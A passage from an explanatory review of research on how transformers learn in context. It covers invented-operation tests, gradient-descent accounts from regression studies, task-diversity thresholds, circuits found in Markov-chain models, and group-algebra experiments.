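A better test would make the steps the only source of information about the procedure. For example, a demonstration could use an invented operation ★, which the model couldn't recognise from training, and give 9 as the answer to 2 ★ 5. The worked solution would square the first number and add 5 in one prompt, but double it and add 5 in the other. If the first number is 2 in every demonstration, the two prompts can have the same questions and answers. For the query 3 ★ 5, squaring gives 14 and doubling gives 11. A model that uses the steps should change its answer when the steps change, while one that relies only on the questions and answers should give the same answer to both prompts. Longer procedures would make the test harder, since here the model only has to use one word, "square" or "double".

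Experimenters could pair each ordinary mathematics question with the solution to a different problem, which would keep the solutions varied, unlike repeating one solution throughout. They could also swap in correct solutions that use another method and check whether the model's own method changes. Such a study would need a condition with no demonstrations, grading that accepts equivalent answers, and a record of which problems' results changed across several random orders.

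Bertsch and colleagues' work suggests a way to test whether models build on one solution as they read the next. They restricted attention so that each demonstration could attend only to nearby ones, while the query could still attend to all of them. Classification accuracy stayed nearly the same, which is what they had predicted would happen if models mainly retrieve useful examples. If models rely on earlier worked solutions to learn from later ones, the same restriction should lower accuracy much more in mathematics.

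## When do copying, task recognition and learning algorithms arise in small transformers?

Researchers can give a model a task it has not met in training by inventing an operation like ★. Another way is to train a small transformer from scratch on data they generate themselves. They then know every task the model has seen, which nobody knows for a large language model, and can calculate how well it would do if it had only memorised those tasks. They can also change the training data and check whether the model starts to solve its tasks differently.

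Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* to test whether a transformer can learn a new task from its prompt or only look up a known one. Their tasks were linear functions $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $x$ and $w$ are lists of 20 numbers. Each training prompt listed inputs with their answers for a new random $w$, and the model had to predict each answer from the pairs before it. On functions it had never seen, its squared error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40, compared with about 1 for always answering zero. The model nearly matched least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear function, which gives exact answers with 20 or more demonstrations.

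Memorizing the training functions can't explain this result. The model was trained on 32 million functions, but even the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2, which is higher than the model's. When Garg and colleagues trained a model on only 10,000 functions, the best match would have given an error of 0.5, yet the model's error was about as low as before. Averaging the answers of the nearest demonstrations also did far worse than the model. The model stayed fairly accurate even when the query came from a different region of the input space than the demonstrations, a case in which a lookup by similarity should fail.

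### Gradient descent in the forward pass

The model must therefore compute something like a fit to the demonstrations, and one proposal is that it uses gradient descent. As derived in the first section, a single step from zero weights amounts to a lookup weighted by similarity. With the error averaged over $n$ demonstrations and a step of size $\eta$, its prediction for a query $x$ is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

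A linear attention head, which is an attention head without the softmax, can compute this exactly. It sums its value vectors, each multiplied by the dot product of its key vector and the query vector. If the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$, the query is $x$ and the output matrix multiplies by $\eta/n$, the head outputs the formula above.

In the first section's example, the demonstrations $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ led to the correct answer, 6, for the query 3. But this worked only because the step size, $\eta = 0.4$ in the formula above, happened to suit those inputs. The demonstrations $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$ come from the same function, yet the same step gives a slope of $0.2 \times (2 + 18) = 4$ and a prediction of 12. Least squares avoids the problem by dividing by the size of the inputs:

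$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2},$$

which gives $10/5 = 2$ in the first case and $20/10 = 2$ in the second. Both methods predict a weighted sum of the demonstrated answers. In the single step, each weight depends only on how similar that demonstration is to the query. In least squares it depends on all the demonstrated inputs, so the method is more than a comparison of the query with one example at a time.

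Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found that a single linear attention layer learns during training to perform one step of gradient descent. The layer's predictions almost matched those of one gradient step with the best fixed step size, and its weights, after rescaling, matched those constructed to perform that step. The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind cannot do better than one such step.

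Deeper models could take one step of gradient descent per layer, but von Oswald and colleagues found that they usually did better than plain gradient descent. The models matched a variant that also changes the inputs at each layer, shrinking them along the directions in which they vary most so that one step size suits every direction better. For a five-layer model, a close match required tuning ten of the variant's parameters, and the trained weights no longer lined up with the construction as simply as in one layer, so the evidence for gradient descent is weaker in deeper models than in one-layer models.

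The construction also needs each input and its answer in the same token, but ordinary prompts put them in separate tokens. A two-layer model used its first layer to combine each input with the neighbouring answer by copying, and its second layer to take one gradient step. The induction circuit also begins by copying information between neighbouring tokens, so copying can be a first step towards a learning algorithm as well as an alternative to one.

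*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) studied standard transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, and proved that they can take a gradient step or update an exact regression solution one demonstration at a time. The deepest trained models matched least squares much more closely than they matched nearest-neighbour lookup. When there were too few demonstrations to determine the function, their predictions matched the function with the smallest weights that fit the demonstrations, as least squares does. When the answers were noisy, their predictions were closest to ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, with the best penalty for that amount of noise.

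Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities from the model's activations. The probes could recover $\sum_i y_i x_i$ at about layer 7 and the fitted weights $w$ at about layer 12, the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. Finding $w$ inside the model is some of the most direct evidence that a transformer infers a function from its prompt. But probes show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to answer.

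### Do language models trained on text do the same?

All these models were trained only on prompts made of regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that such experiments show what a transformer can do with suitable weights, but not what a model trained on ordinary text does.

Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on four classification datasets with up to eight demonstrations. They either put the demonstrations in the prompt or trained the model on them by gradient descent and then gave it the query alone. The two methods changed the model's predictions differently. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between the methods than between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. On news topics, the trained model's accuracy was 42% with eight demonstrations and rose to 69%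 with 512, a level comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. The researchers suggest that the model recognises the task from the demonstrations and draws on what it already knows.

This is good evidence against the claim, which Shen and colleagues attribute to Dai and colleagues, that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. It is less relevant to the regression studies, in which gradient descent adjusts a small predictor held in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried training only one layer's value matrix, guessing that such a predictor might be there, but they could not search every possible part of the model.

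Their argument from the order of the demonstrations likewise counts only against particular algorithms. Gradient descent on all the demonstrations at once gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's answers changed with the order, and they changed more than the results of gradient descent that takes the demonstrations one by one. A model could still run a different algorithm that favours recent examples.

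A third argument, based on sparsity, is weaker because the construction by von Oswald and colleagues is not unique. In a model of LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the numbers in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's matrices are far denser. But describing the residual stream in rotated coordinates would fill the construction's matrices with non-zero numbers without changing what they compute.

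A later defence of the idea covers any transformer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a prompt on a layer is the same as a change to the weights of its MLP. Suppose that an MLP multiplies its input by a weight of 4, and that attention passes it 3 when the prompt has demonstrations and 2 when it doesn't. The result with demonstrations is $4 \times 3 = 12$. Without them, a weight of 6 would give the same result, since $6 \times 2 = 12$, so the demonstrations have the effect of raising the weight by 2. In general, if $a$ is the attention output without the demonstrations and $a'$ the output with them, the smallest change that works is

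$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

The equation is exact, but it holds for any prompt and even for an untrained model, so it is not evidence of learning. The change also depends on the query, so it does not describe a single function that the model infers and applies to every input. Dherin and colleagues show that as the prompt gets longer, the successive changes take the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is largely a matter of algebra, because any series of changes has that form for some choice of error. They recover ordinary least-squares gradient descent exactly only for linear attention with weights they chose themselves.

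Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, make a similar argument about prompts that contain a model's earlier outputs and their scores. They prove that attention can combine the outputs and scores much as a reinforcement learning algorithm would, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Whether language models run gradient descent on ordinary prompts is still an open question.

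### How many training tasks it takes

Garg and colleagues usually gave their model a new function in every training prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead drew the function for each training prompt from a fixed set of $M$ linear functions, so a model could succeed by recognising which function it had been given. They then tested the models on functions outside the set.

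They compared each model with two ideal predictors. The first applies the Bayesian account of task recognition to the $M$ known functions:

$$\hat w = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m w_m, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m\cdot x_i)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the answers. The second is ridge regression, which is the best method when any $w$ is possible. With one input, its slope is $\sum_i x_i y_i / (\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2)$.

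Suppose that training contained only slopes 1 and 4, that the demonstrations are again $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, and that $\sigma^2 = 1$. Slope 1 misses the answers by 1 and 2, and slope 4 misses them by 2 and 4, so the recogniser puts more than 99.9% of its probability on slope 1 and predicts about 3 for $x = 3$. Ridge regression gives a slope of $10/6$ and predicts 5, while the correct answer is 6. More demonstrations would bring ridge regression closer to 6, but would only increase the probability that the recogniser puts on slope 1.

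With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like the recogniser, doing as well as possible on known functions and poorly on new ones. As the number of functions rose, they behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, more training on the same functions made the model more like the recogniser, while above it, more training made the model more like ridge regression.

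The result above the threshold is surprising because the recogniser would have had a lower training loss. The models lost some accuracy on the functions they trained on but became better at new ones. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. Ridge regression is a form of Bayesian inference too, but its prior covers all linear functions rather than only those in the training set.

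The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the range of possible functions grows exponentially. A model with more capacity also needed a greater variety of functions before it stopped relying on the known ones. A smaller transformer made this switch somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 functions.

Three papers from 2026 extend these results. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* reports that error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks, and falls steadily when there are many. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, the tasks are topics that generate documents. With enough topics, the model first learns a general solution, then replaces it with one specialised to the training set. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context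 Learning* defines diversity by the directions in which tasks vary, not by their number, and shows that suitable variety lets a model solve tasks that could not have appeared in training.

### Four circuits in a two-layer transformer

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* identifies circuits behind both kinds of behaviour. As described earlier, its two-layer models trained on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, in this case with ten possible states. The sequence A B A C A B A shows what a model could use to predict the next state. It could count how often each state occurs, which gives A a probability of 4/7. Or it could count what has followed the current state, A, which gives B a probability of 2/3 and C 1/3. A model can use either kind of count to predict directly, or to identify one of the chains it has memorised, so there are four possible strategies. The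 researchers found a circuit for each:

| | Counts single states | Counts which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts from the counts, so it works on new chains | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and an MLP turns the frequencies into a prediction | A statistical induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them |
| Identifies a memorised chain | The frequencies identify the chain, and the MLPs supply its probabilities | A task recognition head encodes every pair of neighbouring states, averages the codes to identify the chain, and uses an MLP to supply its probabilities |

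The two circuits on the right both begin by recording the previous state at each position, but they differ in the second attention layer. In the statistical induction head, this layer attends only to positions that match the current state. In the task recognition head, it attends to the whole sequence and produces a task vector, which the last MLP combines with the current state. The task recognition head can predict well from less of the sequence because its weights already contain the chain's probabilities.

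In this setting, the matching circuit is the one that handles new tasks. It averages what followed each match, which is both a form of copying and a standard way to estimate the probabilities of an unknown chain. "Copying" and "learning algorithm" are therefore both accurate descriptions, much as "lookup" and "gradient descent" both describe the one-step formula.

All the models first learned to count single states. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised them, while those trained on more abruptly formed an induction head. The researchers explain this threshold as a race between memorising, which takes longer with more chains, and forming an induction head, which takes about the same time however many there are. To test this, they slowed the learning of the induction circuit, which roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the model which chain each sequence came from made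 memorising easier and raised the threshold about tenfold.

With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the models generalised at first but memorised the chains if training continued. Above 7,000, a figure the researchers extrapolated, the models seem unable to store the chains at all. In 64 training runs that differed only in their random seeds, with the number of chains near the first threshold, some models formed an induction head and others never did. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that the starting weights of simplified transformers can determine which of several in-context circuits emerges.

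However, a task vector can also support more than task recognition. In a simplified network that could not form an induction head, the same encode-and-average circuit learned to predict new chains when it was trained on enough chains and the vector had at least about 100 numbers. A vector of that size can hold all the transition probabilities between ten states, so it could describe a new chain instead of identifying a known one.

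### Algebra with symbols that change meaning

Regression and Markov chains both reduce to estimating numbers. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, used a task closer to logical deduction. They trained a four-layer transformer on facts about finite groups. A finite group is a finite set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third according to certain laws, as in adding hours on a clock. Each sequence contained up to 200 facts such as "xy = z", and the 16 symbols changed meaning between sequences, so the model could not store what any symbol stood for.

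The model was nearly perfect even when the prompt never gave the answer to the query or to the same query with its two symbols reversed. It was also nearly perfect on eight-element groups absent from training. Accuracy was lower on structures that obey fewer of the group laws, and it collapsed on magmas, which need not obey any. This is expected, because without such laws a missing fact can't be inferred from the known ones.

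Besides copying repeated facts, the model had three mechanisms. The first copied the answer to "yx" when the query was "xy". More than 97% of the time, the attention head responsible promoted whatever answer it attended to, even in groups where order matters and that answer was wrong.

The second mechanism handles the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, as zero does in addition. One head raises the scores of both symbols in the query, and another lowers the score of the one that earlier facts show to be the identity, which leaves the correct answer. Todd and colleagues could switch on the first effect by pushing the activations in a single direction, and the second by inserting a false fact about the identity.

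The third works by elimination. Suppose a group has three elements, $p$, $q$ and $r$, and the prompt contains these facts:

```
qp = q
qr = p
qq =
```

Combining $q$ with different elements must give different results. The answer can't be $q$ or $p$, so it is $r$, even though $r$ has not been the answer to anything. Todd and colleagues found one set of directions in the activations that represents the elements of the group and another that represents the elements already ruled out. When they transferred the first set from one sequence to another, the model gave the answer implied by the transferred elements and the second sequence's ruled-out elements 99.8% of the time.

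Elimination is good evidence that copying isn't the full explanation, because no fact in the prompt directly gives the right answer. The model learned to copy first and then went on to master elimination, even though copying could already solve about 90% of queries in the longest sequences. It was much weaker at chaining facts, which requires using the result of one to look up another. It learned this skill last and was about 60% accurate on problems designed to require it.

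### From small transformers to language models

The constructions in small transformers show that the architecture does not prevent a large transformer from fitting a function or eliminating wrong answers in a forward pass. Researchers have also independently found some of the same components, induction heads and task vectors, in language models. They have not yet found a full circuit in those models that builds and reads a task vector, but the task recognition head is a specific proposal for what to look for.

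These thresholds do not transfer to language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, let alone count them. Tasks in text also overlap, and some occur far more often than others, whereas these experiments used separate tasks that were equally common. A language model could memorise the common tasks and use a general method for the rest.

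The tasks in these experiments are also new only in a limited sense. A new regression task is another linear function, and a new group obeys the same laws as the groups in training. As with the new dice described earlier, the models learned the procedure in training and took only the coefficients, probabilities or facts from the prompt.

Training data probably help determine the mechanism in larger models too. The small models of Chan and colleagues generalised by rule only after training on sequences that required it, and Gao and Gao's trained copy of the label-lookup circuit developed a gate only when copying was sometimes a mistake. The effect of size is harder to predict. More capacity lets a model memorise more tasks, which favours task recognition, but large models also train on far more varied text, which favours general methods.
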